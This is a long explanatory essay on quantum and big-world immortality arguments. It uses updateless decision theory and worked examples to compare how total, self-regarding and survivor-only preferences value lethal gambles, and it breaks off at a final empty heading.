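# Selfish and total preferences in updateless answers to quantum and big-world immortality arguments

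## What is the argument that you should always expect to survive?

Quantum immortality is the thesis that a person should always expect to survive, whatever the danger, because some version of that person always does. It rests on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs. A similar argument reaches the same conclusion from the size of the universe alone. If space is vast enough, it contains exact duplicates of you, and some of them outlive any accident that kills you here. Physicists and philosophers have disputed these arguments since the 1980s, mostly as puzzles about belief, but they also raise a problem about choice. Someone who is certain to survive seems to have no selfish reason to give weight to the futures in which she dies, and that would overturn ordinary prudence.

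### The quantum version

Many-worlds removes collapse from the usual quantum theory and adds nothing. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, reduces it to the single postulate that every isolated system evolves according to the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of motion in quantum theory. The universe is an isolated system, so it evolves that way too, and no measurement "collapses" to a single result. Suppose a particle is in a combination of two states, α|up⟩ + β|down⟩, where the numbers α and β are called amplitudes. An observer who measures the particle enters a combination as well: α|up, and she sees up⟩ + β|down, and she sees down⟩. Each term is a *branch*. Everett never postulated a moment at which the world splits, a point that Wilson (2020) repeats in *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic*. Talk of branching is shorthand for terms that have, for practical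 purposes, stopped interfering with one another.

The *measure*, or weight, of a branch is its squared amplitude, here |α|² or |β|², and the measures of all the branches sum to one. In a single-world theory these numbers are the probabilities of the results. In many-worlds both results happen, so the measure is used like a probability but isn't the chance that one result happens instead of the other. Tegmark illustrates this with *n* measurements, each with two results of equal measure, which produce 2ⁿ branches of equal measure. When *n* is large, the observers in almost all of these branches have recorded a patternless list of about half ups and half downs, so the results look random to them.

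Now let one of the outcomes be fatal. According to Ćirković, in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?*, the physicist Euan Squires seems to have been the first to write about this case, in 1986. Several others reached it independently, and it drew little attention before Tegmark's paper. Most versions involve a deliberate gamble, but the cleanest example needs no gambler. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a philosophical defence of taking the argument seriously, uses vacuum decay. The space around us may be in a "false vacuum", a state that is stable for very long periods without being the lowest in energy. A random quantum fluctuation could then start a bubble of true vacuum, which would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything it met. Nobody could see it coming. Suppose, with absurd pessimism, that branches in which such a bubble arrives tonight have a total measure of one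 half. The argument then runs:

1. Every outcome with non-zero measure occurs, so there are branches with the bubble and branches without it.
2. In a branch without it, somebody wakes tomorrow with your memories and character. That person is your successor.
3. In a branch with the bubble you have no further experiences, because being dead is not an experience.
4. What you should expect is whatever your successors will experience.
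5. So you should expect, with certainty, to wake tomorrow.

The conclusion would be the same if the probability were 0.999 instead of one half, or if the danger were repeated every night for a century, as long as some branch contains a survivor.

The best-known statement of the third premise comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who lectured on the subject in 2001. *Expecting Immortality* (2007), a blog essay on the lecture, quotes Lewis's view that the experience of being dead "should never be expected to any degree at all". Lewis had held something like this view since about 1960, when he read a magazine story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter but actually duplicated its customers and killed the originals. Lewis did not think this was very wrong, as long as the killing wasn't unpleasant, because he thought the traveller should anticipate the experiences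 of the copy who arrives. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* prints a letter in which Lewis sums up this attitude: "One surviving branch is good enough. Who needs two?"

That remark assumes a view of personal identity. Ćirković imagines an experimenter, Hugh, who faces an even chance of death, and asks what "Hugh will survive" means once the world branches. If Hugh exists in all the branches, the sentence means that he survives in at least one of them, which is certain. If new people replace him in every branch, it is false. If he exists in some branches and not in others, its probability is the ordinary 50 per cent. Defenders of the argument need the first reading or something close to it. Many find support in the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity is what matters and that no further fact makes one successor "really" you.

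The argument also needs death to come without warning. If you could see the bubble coming, your doomed successor would experience something, and, as *Expecting Immortality* points out, part of your expectation should then go to seeing the danger approach and experiencing nothing after that. A delay between branching and death is also a problem, because a person already in a doomed branch might not know it and would not be justified in feeling certain of survival. Even vacuum decay may involve such a delay, depending on when branching happens. If a bubble formed five billion light-years away and is about to arrive, then on one view we have been in a doomed branch all along, and on another we have not branched yet. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* adopts the second view for its ideal case.

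Ordinary deaths are far from the ideal because most are slow. Turchin (2018), who is sympathetic to the argument, observes in *Forever and Again* that slow dying raises the share of survivors who are injured and in pain. Turchin therefore counts the idea as one of the strongest arguments against suicide.

### Where the dead branches drop out

The first three premises establish only that somebody like you will wake up tomorrow. The fourth turns this into a certainty that *you* will, and it does so by changing the weights. Peter J. Lewis, a philosopher of physics and a different Lewis, spelled out the change in 2000. Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, quotes the passage: when an observer has successors in only some of the outcomes, the usual probabilities for those outcomes must be "renormalized until they sum to one". This is *survival-conditioning*.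 If branch *i* has measure $m_i$, and $S$ is the set of branches in which you survive, then the weight you give to a surviving branch becomes

$$\frac{m_i}{\sum_{j \in S} m_j}$$

and the other branches get no weight at all.

Suppose the branch where the bubble kills you has measure 0.90, a quiet morning without a lottery win has 0.06, and a quiet morning with a win has 0.04. If you condition on surviving, you drop the first branch and rescale the other two, keeping their ratio of three to two. The quiet morning without a win then has a probability of 60 per cent, and the one with a win has 40 per cent. The night looks the same to you as one with no bubble and those same chances.

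*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* states explicitly that the argument requires discarding the branches where you die, rather than giving them a value of zero. If the quiet morning is worth 5 and the win 10, counting death as zero makes the dangerous night worth 0.06 × 5 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.7. Discarding death makes it worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, which is more than the 5 from a certain quiet morning.

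Papineau objects that although tomorrow's survivor will rightly be certain of having survived, it does not follow that you should be certain tonight that you will survive. In the original example, half the measure of your future contains the bubble. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that Papineau treats measures as objective probabilities, which many-worlds does not contain, since everything happens. It argues that "What should I expect?" can mean either "What will happen?", which the full measures answer, or "Where will I find myself, given that I have a successor somewhere?" This distinction is persuasive, but it does not fully support the immortalist, because nothing in the physics makes the second question the right one to act on. Papineau himself traces the dispute to two rival premises about which outcomes a rational agent should count.

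### Duplicates in a very large universe

The argument does not need quantum branching. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* defines a "Big World" as a universe that is large relative to the space of possibilities. Such a universe has more room than there are different ways to fill it, so arrangements of matter repeat. Tegmark (2007) argues in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* that standard cosmology describes such a universe. Observations are consistent with an infinite space in which matter is spread evenly on the largest scales, and inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe, would have produced every possible starting arrangement somewhere.

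Tegmark crudely estimates that your nearest exact copy is about $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away, and the nearest copy of our entire observable universe about $10^{10^{115}}$ metres away. The second estimate comes from counting possible arrangements of protons. A region the size of our observable universe has room for roughly $10^{115}$ protons, and each place is either full or empty, so there are $2^{10^{115}}$ possible arrangements before one has to recur.

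Turchin uses the name "big-world immortality" for the resulting thesis that every moment of experience has a next one somewhere. The thesis requires that the universe be big enough to hold copies of you whose lives go differently from here on, and that the right theory of identity be "copy-friendly", so that a good enough duplicate's future counts as yours.

The second condition requires more here than in the quantum case. A successor in another branch developed from you by ordinary causation, and remembers your yesterday because you lived it. The duplicate $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away has never had any contact with you and is connected to you only by resemblance. You can consistently accept the successor as a continuation of your life and reject the duplicate.

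Tegmark also concludes that, because all your duplicates feel that they are you, you could not compute your own future even with complete knowledge of the cosmos. You could at best assign probabilities to what comes next. But if you are one of many duplicates and cannot tell which, you may well be one of those about to die. To be certain of survival, the immortalist has to add that you are all of the duplicates at once, or that it makes no difference which one you are.

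Infinite space contains infinitely many copies who die and infinitely many who live, so comparing them requires a rule for weighting regions. Tegmark describes this "measure problem" as serious and, for some multiverse theories, unsolved. Given such a rule, both arguments can use the same terms. A "branch" can also be a region of a very large universe, and its "measure" is then the weight that the rule assigns to it.

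### Looking forward and looking back

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* rightly separates two claims. The *prospective* claim is that, before a danger, you may discount the branches in which you will die. The *retrospective* claim is that, after the danger, your survival is evidence about what kind of world you live in.

Tegmark was originally interested in whether survival could be evidence for many-worlds. In a single-world theory the probability of surviving ten even chances of death is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so a survivor could reject all such theories with about 99.9 per cent confidence. If many-worlds made her survival certain, surviving multiplies the odds in its favour by 1,024. Wilson describes many-worlds as testable "privately", because the survivor can't pass her evidence on to others. An onlooker will almost certainly see a death whichever theory is true.

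Papineau rejected this inference in a later article (2004). The survivor learns that *she* survived, not just that somebody did, and Papineau holds that her survival was no likelier on many-worlds than on its rivals. The factor of 1,024 then cancels, leaving the odds unchanged. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* compares this with the philosopher Roger White's objection to using a multiverse to explain why the constants of physics permit life. White objected that the existence of other universes does not make it any likelier that *this* one is habitable. The paper adds that if no further fact singles out the real you, "I am the survivor" is uninformative when the only survivor says it. This is a difficulty for people who accept multiverse explanations and Parfit's view of identity but agree with Papineau about survival. It does not refute Papineau, since White's objection still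 has defenders.

A story in the same paper illustrates the difference between the two claims. A civilisation discovers that its power plants should have been triggering vacuum decay constantly for twenty years. Its scientists eventually agree on the retrospective claim that many-worlds is true and they are living in rare surviving branches. This doesn't settle whether to shut the plants down, and the characters keep arguing about it.

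### Knowing the world and knowing your place in it

If you already accept many-worlds, waking up tomorrow tells you nothing new about what the universe contains, because you knew tonight that some branch would have a survivor in it. An *uncentred* description of a world includes only facts like this, stated from no particular standpoint. A *centred* description adds a standpoint. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) gives the usual definition, an ordered pair of an objective world and a subject within it. When you wake, you learn a centred fact about where you are.

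The standard test case for beliefs of this kind is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She cannot tell the awakenings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), as Ćirković states it, every observer should reason as if she were a random sample from the set of all observers. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, applying SSA to awakenings leaves the probability of heads at 1/2, because Beauty would wake up either way. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also gives more weight to worlds with more observers in her position. Tails leads to two awakenings and heads to one, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Both answers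 still have able defenders.

Beauty can settle some practical questions without choosing between them. On Sunday she could decide how much she would pay, at every awakening, for a ticket worth £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she should accept any price below 67p, because she buys two winning tickets if the coin lands tails. If she cares about the average result per awakening, her limit is 50p. She has chosen a *policy*, a rule fixed in advance for what to do after each possible observation, and judged it by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much she values it. Both calculations treat the coin as fair and differ only in what she values.

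Updateless decision theory (UDT) generalises that Sunday calculation, and anthropic decision theory (ADT), which Stuart Armstrong developed for agents unsure which copy they are, takes a similar approach. The updateless reply to the immortality argument is to ask which policy is best across all the branches, at their original measures and including the ones with the bubble, instead of asking what you should expect tonight. This doesn't exclude a branch merely because nobody is left in it to observe anything. But you can't say which policy is best until you decide how much such a branch matters to you. Turchin concedes that the importance of a shrinking measure depends on a person's type of preferences. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare across all branches will count a branch with no survivors as an enormous loss, while someone who cares only about how her surviving copies fare on average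 will not count it at all, even though the two agree on all the physics.

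## How does an updateless agent value a policy that leaves some branches without a survivor?

An updateless agent values a policy that leaves some branches without a survivor the same way she values any other policy. She assigns a value to each branch that would follow from it, multiplies that value by the branch's measure, and adds up the results. The value she assigns to a branch without her can change whether a gamble is worth taking.

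### Ranking policies

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out the first version of UDT as a design for a decision-making program, such as an AI. The program receives an input containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. Dai treats the universe as a larger program that runs the decision-maker, perhaps in several places at once. For each possible output, the decision-maker works out how the larger program would run, and it returns the output that leads to the run it values most. If it is unsure which universe it is in, it maximises expected utility over the candidates.

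Dai later revised the theory so that the agent picks a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states that revision briefly and formally. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of every available mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. When an input arrives, she only looks up the matching output.

For a quantum gamble, the procedure comes to this:

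1. Take one policy and list the branches, including any in which you would not survive.
2. Write down each branch's original measure.
3. Work out what would happen in each branch if you followed the policy, and use your utility function to put a value on it.
4. Multiply each value by its measure and add the results.
5. Do the same for the other policies and follow the one with the highest total.

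In symbols, if $m_i$ is the measure of branch $i$ and $U_i(\pi)$ is the value of what happens there under policy $\pi$, the agent maximises

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i m_i\,U_i(\pi).$$

The policy changes what happens to you in each branch, but not the $m_i$.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard example, shows how updateless choice differs from deciding on the spot. A traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who can read her intentions perfectly will take her to town only if she is going to pay on arrival. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, assigns a utility of 0 to staying in the desert, 10 to getting back to civilisation, and a loss of 1 to paying. Once in town, a traveller who decides on the spot compares 10 for keeping her money with 9 for paying, so she keeps it. But the driver never picks up a traveller who reasons like that. Before the ride, a policy of paying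 is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0, so an updateless traveller pays. In AlephNeil's summary, a UDT agent stops conditioning on what she has observed and maximises her *unconditional* expected utility.

Philosophers call this standard *ex ante*, meaning "from beforehand". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, express it by asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some time before she found herself in the problem. For a gamble that branches tonight, that time could be this afternoon.

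### Why "I am alive" does not rescale the weights

The hitchhiker in town has learned that she got out of the desert alive. An ordinary Bayesian would drop the possibilities in which she didn't and rescale the probabilities of the rest. An updateless hitchhiker doesn't need to, because her policy already includes the instruction "if I find myself in town, pay". She uses the observation that she is in town to pick which instruction to follow, but it doesn't change the weights that made this policy the best one.

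Dai similarly argues that, when choosing its response to an input, an agent can ignore any universe it cares about that never gives it that input and doesn't depend on its response. It therefore doesn't have to "set the probabilities of those programs to 0 and renormalize". The agent can ignore these universes because its choice makes no difference to them, not because it is absent from them.

In everyday problems the two reasons usually pick out the same possibilities, so UDT reproduces ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Dai checks this with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program designed to maximize the average score of its predictions, over all possible orders of the balls, will predict red at each draw with a probability equal to the share of red balls left, as a Bayesian would. In a lethal gamble, the two reasons pick out different possibilities. The agent is missing from some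 branches *because* of what she chose, so her choice makes a great deal of difference to those branches.

If an observation leaves you with a measure of 0.3 whatever you do, dividing every policy's score by 0.3 doesn't change their ranking. But conditioning on survival divides each policy's score by the measure in which *that policy* leaves you alive. This measure is near one for a safe policy and small for a dangerous one, so the division can reverse their order.

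*SUDT* (Benja Fallenstein, 2014) presents a simplified version of UDT for problems about observers and gives an example of how badly updating can go wrong. A powerful being makes a million copies of you and tosses a biased coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. On heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. On tails, one copy wakes in a green room and the rest wake in red ones. Everyone in a green room must then choose heads or tails, and humanity survives only if the choice matches the coin.

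A policy of choosing tails saves humanity with probability 999 in 1,000, while a policy of choosing heads saves it with probability 1 in 1,000. Yet if you wake in a green room, heads seems the obvious choice, because weighting the possibilities by the number of copies who see green gives odds of about a thousand to one that the coin landed heads. Fallenstein allows that these updated odds may be the right ones for satisfying your curiosity about the coin, but they give the wrong answer when you put them straight into an expected-utility calculation.

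One reader made the good objection that updating isn't at fault here, because a copy in the heads world bears only a small part of the responsibility for the joint decision. Multiplying the thousand-to-one odds by a one-in-a-million share of responsibility favors tails again. Cooper and colleagues develop this approach much further. They look for beliefs about one's own location that would let a causal decision theorist, who counts only what her act brings about, follow the policy that is best ex ante. They prove that such beliefs exist for a wide class of problems, provided that the rest of the world depends smoothly enough on the agent's policy. When the dependence is discontinuous, they show that in some cases no reasonable theory of such beliefs will always achieve this.

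An agent who carefully updates on her own existence can still choose well. This doesn't help the immortalist much, because the beliefs that Cooper and colleagues construct concern where the agent is when she chooses. Every outcome that can follow from her choice, including a fatal one, keeps its probability and utility.

### When the choice decides whether you exist

An agent's preferences can also produce the effect of updating. Suppose an agent assigns the same value to every outcome in which she isn't there as a conscious observer. If her choice doesn't affect whether she is there, these outcomes add the same amount to the value of every policy. She therefore ranks policies as she would if she deleted those outcomes and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. Fallenstein discusses this reinterpretation in reply to a reader who had proposed an agent with no interest in worlds outside her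 own.

Fallenstein doesn't call such an agent irrational, since a decision theory takes an agent's values as part of the problem and isn't meant to correct them. But Fallenstein gives two reasons for not adopting these preferences to rescue updating. One is personal: Fallenstein imagined being a merely possible person whose choices could still affect the real world, and found that such a person would still care about it. This reason will carry weight only with readers who reach the same conclusion.

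The other reason applies whatever your values are. If the choice determines whether you are a conscious observer at all, your decision can depend on how much value you assign to not existing. Bayesian updating doesn't use such a number. If you adopted the constant only to imitate updating, it would drive decisions it was never meant to influence.

An invented case shows how updating goes wrong when existence is at stake. A fair coin tossed long ago settled whether a distant city thrives, which is worth 100, or fails, which is worth 0. You are asleep. If the coin landed heads, a perfect predictor wakes you only if you would press a button on waking. If it landed tails, the predictor wakes you only if you would not press it. Otherwise you never wake. Being awake is worth 10 to you, and pressing the button loses you 1 and does nothing else.

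You wake up. If you press, you must be in the heads world, where the total is 100 + 10 − 1 = 109. If you don't, you must be in the tails world, where it is 10. After conditioning on being awake, pressing looks better by 99, as if the button could save the city. Adding up both worlds at their original weights removes the illusion:

- Pressing gives ½ × 109 + ½ × 0 = 54.5.
- Not pressing gives ½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55.

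The city thrives with probability one half whether or not you press, and pressing only wastes 1. Assigning a constant value to the worlds in which you never wake doesn't fix the mistake, because both policies leave you asleep in one of the two worlds. The constant cancels, and the comparison is again between 109 and 10. An agent who cared about the city only if she was awake would be right to press, but few people have preferences like that.

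### Three ways to value your own absence

In a lethal gamble, your choice also determines which branches you exist in, so your preferences must include a value for branches without you. Let $M$ be the total measure of the branches in which you survive under a given policy, and $u$ your survivors' average welfare, weighted by measure. Three rules for valuing a policy cover the main positions.

**Total preferences** add up everything of value in every branch. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, writes the sum as

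$$U_{total} = \sum_i \sum_p m_{ip}\,q_{ip},$$

where $m_{ip}$ is the measure of person $p$'s consciousness in branch $i$, and $q_{ip}$ is the quality of that person's life per unit of measure. If you are dead in a branch, your own term there is zero, but everyone else's terms remain.

**Self-regarding preferences with a death constant** count only your own welfare, and give a fixed value $C$ to any branch in which you don't exist. A policy is then worth

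$$M u + (1-M)\,C.$$

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes one kind of selfish agent who gets 0 in a world without her, which amounts to setting $C = 0$.

**Survivor-only preferences**, which the immortality argument needs, rank policies by $u$ and ignore $M$. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* carefully states the principle behind them: rational agents should consider only their living successors when assessing utility that comes from personal experience. The agent can still care about bereaved friends for other reasons.

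An agent faces a single gamble, with numbers invented for this report. If she declines, her life is worth 10 in every branch. If she plays, her life is worth 12 in half the measure, and she dies in the other half. The danger is an unintended side effect of something she wants to do, and death would be sudden. Other people's welfare adds up to 100 in the branches where she lives and 95 in those where she dies.

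| Preferences | Decline | Play | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 + 10 = 110 | ½ × 112 + ½ × 95 = 103.5 | Decline |
| Self-regarding, $C = 0$ | 10 | ½ × 12 + ½ × 0 = 6 | Decline |
| Survivor-only | 10 | 12 | Play |

All three agents use the same measures and procedure. The survivor-only agent plays because of what she values, and she doesn't have to believe she is certain to survive.

The middle row depends on $C$, the value the agent assigns to not existing. Playing and declining are equally good when ½ × 12 + ½ × $C$ = 10, so the break-even value is 8. A self-regarding agent plays if she values not existing at more than 8, on a scale where her present life is worth 10. Most people would value it far lower. The break-even value falls quickly as the risk shrinks. If the branches without a survivor had a measure of only 0.01, it would be (10 − 0.99 × 12) ÷ 0.01 = −188, and an agent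 with $C = 0$ would accept the risk.

The zero on a utility scale is arbitrary, so setting $C = 0$ is not a neutral choice that gives death no value. Fallenstein notes that adding the same constant to all of an agent's utilities leaves their meaning unchanged. If we subtract 10 from the value of each life in the gamble, declining is worth 0 and surviving the gamble is worth 2. If death stays at 0, playing is now worth 1, so the agent plays. To preserve her original preferences, we have to lower the value of death to −10 too. Setting death to zero therefore has no definite meaning until we specify which kind of life is also worth zero. This is usually taken to be a life that is just barely not worth having.

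When a self-regarding agent's choice has no effect on $M$, the term $(1-M)\,C$ is the same for every policy, so she ranks her options by $u$ whatever value she gives to $C$. If a vacuum bubble will destroy 0.9 of tonight's measure whatever you do, you may as well plan tomorrow on the assumption that you will be there. People plan this way when they book holidays, without committing themselves to any view about immortality.

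Mallah traces the appeal of the immortality argument to a habit of treating measure and effective probability as the same thing. Mallah defines the *effective probability* of an outcome as the measure of consciousness that experiences it, divided by the total measure of consciousness at the time. The habit forms because the total stays constant when nobody is born or dies, so the two quantities are proportional and an agent can use either. When deaths shrink the total, the effective probabilities of the surviving branches rise, but their measures are the same as if nobody had died elsewhere.

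Mallah thinks most defenders of the argument want more measure and have confused it with probability. This rests on Mallah's conversations with them, so it is weak evidence about what immortalists in general want. It also doesn't apply to someone who understands the distinction and still cares only about $u$. Mallah admits this, writing that there is no such thing as a correct or incorrect utility function.

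### A death constant that moves with the choice

Survivor-only preferences look simpler than the self-regarding kind, since they seem to do without a value for death. In fact they are equivalent to using a value for death that changes from policy to policy. Put $C = u$ into the self-regarding formula:

$$M u + (1-M)\,u = u.$$

The result is the survivor-only value. If some measure is lost ($M < 1$), no other substitution gives this value, because setting $M u + (1-M)\,C$ equal to $u$ gives $(1-M)(C-u) = 0$, which requires $C = u$. An agent who ignores the branches without her therefore gives each policy the same score as an agent who fills those branches with the average welfare of that policy's survivors.

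Perhaps some fixed constant could produce the same *ranking* of policies, even if the scores were different. It can't. Take two policies whose survivors do equally well, at level $u$, but which leave different measures alive, $M_1$ and $M_2$. A survivor-only agent is indifferent between them. For an agent with a fixed death constant, the difference in value is

$$(M_1 - M_2)(u - C),$$

which is zero only if $C = u$. Now take another such pair whose survivors live at a different level, $u'$. Indifference there requires $C = u'$. No single number can equal both. A fixed constant can match the survivor-only verdict in a particular gamble, as any $C$ above 8 does in the example, but it can't match it in all of them.

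All averages behave this way. Leaving absent pupils out of a class average gives the same figure as assigning each of them the average mark of those present. This is harmless if the absences have nothing to do with the teaching. But if a teacher is choosing between two methods and one drives weaker pupils away, the average will make that method look better than it is.

The survivor-only agent in effect values the branch without her at whatever she receives where she survives. In the gamble that is 12, more than the 10 she would have had in the fatal branch by declining, so she counts dying there as better than living there moderately happy. If the survivors' prize rises from 12 to 20, the value of the fatal branch also rises to 20, although nothing in that branch has changed. If the prize falls to 9, the fatal branch is worth 9 and she declines.

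An immortalist can reply that this misdescribes the view, because the agent discards the fatal branches instead of assigning them a value. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* compares this to asking what sort of home you could provide if you had a child. You leave out the childless future because your income in it doesn't affect the answer.

That is a fair account of how the agent thinks, and nobody can prove from her choices that she is assigning the lost branches a value instead of leaving them out. But the comparison with the child works against the conclusion. You can answer "What home could I provide?" by looking only at the futures that contain a child, but "Should I have a child?" also requires looking at the futures without one. A choice about a lethal gamble resembles the second question, since it determines how much measure will contain a successor. To compare playing with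 declining, the agent must take some attitude to the lost half of the measure, and ignoring it has the same effect on her choices as valuing it at 12.

UDT allows this attitude. In Dai's most general version, a utility function can evaluate a whole collection of histories together instead of valuing each one separately and adding. Survivor-only preferences fit that version, but they don't fit the simple sum $\sum_i m_i\,U_i$ if $U_i$ may depend only on what happens in branch $i$, because the value of a branch without the agent depends on the other branches. An agent with these preferences can still be updateless. She keeps all the original measures, calculates $u$ for each policy in advance, and commits to the gamble.

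A survivor-only agent's choices will nevertheless often resemble those of someone who updates. In the hitchhiker case, suppose that the driver misreads her in 1 per cent of the measure, and that she doesn't survive if he leaves her behind. Paying then gives $M = 0.99$ and $u = 9$, while refusing gives $M = 0.01$ and $u = 10$. With a death constant of zero, paying is worth 8.91 and refusing 0.1. A survivor-only agent compares 9 with 10 and refuses, as did the traveller who waited until she was in town to decide. In 99 per cent of the measure she is left in the desert. If the driver never misreads her, refusing leaves no survivors. Their average welfare is then zero divided by zero, so the survivor-only rule cannot rank the two policies.

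## What does an agent with total preferences decide?

An agent with total preferences would refuse the gamble even if nobody would grieve for her. In the example above, playing lowers her total from 110 to 103.5, a loss of 6.5. Other people's grief accounts for 2.5 of this. The other 4 comes from her own contribution, which falls from 10 to an average of 6 because she gets 12 in only half of the branches.

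An agent with total preferences has a utility function that takes a whole branch as its input, including the parts she will never experience. People already have preferences like this when they write wills, or care about the passengers of a rocket that has gone too far away for any signal from it to reach us. An agent can care in the same way about branches in which she is dead. She may agree with the immortalist that she will never experience a fatal branch and still want that branch to go well, so whether she believes in quantum immortality doesn't settle whether she will take a gamble.

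### The doomsday lottery

In the internet discussions that Mallah followed, people's main reason for not acting on the immortality argument was concern for those they would leave behind, ahead of any doubt about the argument itself. This concern makes their refusal look easier to explain than it is, so we should also consider a case with no grieving relatives.

Suppose a vacuum bubble will destroy the Earth without warning in every branch where a certain lottery ticket loses. People on Earth survive only in the branches where the ticket wins, and nobody is left to mourn in the others. Anyone whose only objection was the grief of the bereaved should now be keen to buy the ticket. Most of us would think this version far worse, which suggests that grief was not the main objection.

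For comparison, an ordinary ticket has the same price, odds and prize, but no bubble. To keep the numbers small, we can assume that humanity is a hundred people whose lives are worth 10 each, and that an empty Earth is worth 0. The ticket wins in a measure of 0.01. Winning raises the value of the buyer's life to 12, and losing lowers it to 9 because of the ticket's price.

| Choice | Value of a winning branch | Value of a losing branch | Measure-weighted total | Average for the buyer's survivors |
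|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Ordinary ticket | 1,002 | 999 | 999.03 | 9.03 |
| Doomsday ticket | 1,002 | 0 | 10.02 | 12 |

The winning branches are identical for both tickets, so the bubble doesn't make anybody richer. It only removes the branches in which the buyer is slightly poorer and everyone else is fine. An agent with total preferences therefore sees the ordinary ticket as a mildly bad bet and the doomsday ticket as a catastrophe, while a survivor-only agent ranks the doomsday ticket first.

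The blog post *Quantum suicide what worlds count* (2012) makes the same comparison for a lottery between two strangers. It concludes that the choice between the lethal version and the harmless one should depend almost entirely on whether you would rather be dead if you lost the money. The comparison assumes that a losing life is better than no life, which is plausible if losing means having less money and being sad for a while. If losing led to years of torment, an agent with total preferences might prefer to be dead in that branch.

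The comparison also assumes that a losing branch adds its own value to the total, whatever happens in the others. Someone who averages across branches rejects this, because removing a life worth 9 raises the average of a set that also contains a life worth 12. The blog post calls averaging a confusion, the same one that leads people from total to average utilitarianism. But someone can prefer a high average without making any mistake about the physics. The comparison does show that such a person wants her losing selves gone, although they would be glad to be alive and the winners gain nothing from their absence.

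Total preferences don't forbid all risk. If the doomsday ticket lost with measure $q$, buying it would be worth $(1-q) \times 1{,}002$, which exceeds 1,000 when $q$ is below about 0.2 per cent. With eight billion people instead of a hundred, the same small prize would justify a risk of at most about one in 40 billion.

### Lost measure does not move to the survivors

Mallah argues that survivors inherit nothing from the branches that die, though the thought that they do is part of the immortality argument's appeal. The argument starts with a universe that has no quantum branching, where many distant planets hold exact copies of one person and half of the copies are about to die. Suppose first that dying takes several minutes. During that time some copies are unharmed and others are dying, and nobody would deny that harm had been done. Once the dying are dead, the unharmed are just as they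 were, because consciousness has not jumped into them from the dead.

Now suppose the deaths are instantaneous. The survivors are physically identical to those in the slow version, so they cannot have gained anything either. In both versions, the total amount of consciousness halves.

Mallah thinks it makes no difference that each copy on a planet is a separate individual with his own fate, while in the quantum case one person divides. If you vanished here while an exact copy appeared elsewhere, as in a science-fiction transporter, you would have nothing to fear. The lethal gamble differs from the transporter because no new copy replaces the one that is lost.

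In the quantum case, Mallah takes the amount of consciousness in a branch to be proportional to its squared amplitude. For a person's total to stay constant through a lethal gamble, the surviving branch would have to gain consciousness at the moment the person died in another branch. But no physical influence passes between the branches to cause this. On a functionalist view, which holds that minds depend on what physical processes do, the consciousness in a branch depends only on what happens there.

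Mallah uses this point against the philosopher Paul Tappenden, who argued that a person's expectations need not follow the branch measures when death is one of the outcomes. Mallah supposes that Tappenden had such a transfer of consciousness in mind. This reading is uncharitable, since Tappenden may have been talking only about expectation.

Mallah also considers the possibility that a single branch could hold as much consciousness as there was before the split. A harmless measurement with two results would then double the number of observers. Measuring particles would amount to cloning yourself, and failing to do it would waste an enormous opportunity to create life. Another blog post, *Many-worlds implies the future matters more* (2012), mistakenly treated branches this way, counting them instead of weighing them. It argued that a chocolate break in two hours is worth far more than one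 in an hour, because vastly more copies of you will be there to enjoy it. The author added a correction the same day.

A lethal gamble destroys measure whatever anyone values, so an immortalist who thinks it moves her into better branches is wrong about what it does. Whether the loss matters is a separate question. People in a branch of tiny measure feel as alive as anyone else, but their happiness is usually given less weight because measure is treated as the amount of an experience, like a head count in an ordinary population. Some philosophers reject this reasoning and deny that measure should affect how much we care.

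### Real branches and merely possible ones

An agent with total preferences doesn't need to know whether many-worlds is true. In a single chancy world, the measures would be the probabilities of possible outcomes, so her weighted sum gives each policy the same score under both theories. The doomsday ticket is worth 10.02 whether 99 per cent of the branches lose the Earth or there is a 99 per cent chance of losing the only Earth. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* calls people "mortalists" if they think many-worlds leaves us in the same position as an observer in one chancy universe, and counts Papineau, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace among them.

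The two theories agree only because the agent adds up value across branches. Suppose humanity has two plans for averting a disaster. Exactly one will work, and nobody has any idea which. If everyone adopts the first plan, there is an even chance that humanity survives in all the resulting branches and an even chance that it survives in none. If a quantum coin picks the plan, half the measure follows each plan, so humanity is certain to survive in half. An agent with total preferences is indifferent, since she expects half the full value either way. Someone who mainly wants there to be survivors in some branches will choose the quantum coin. A forum article from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute proposes a similar method as protection against extinction, and acknowledges that it would be useless if many-worlds were false.

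### When existence somewhere is enough

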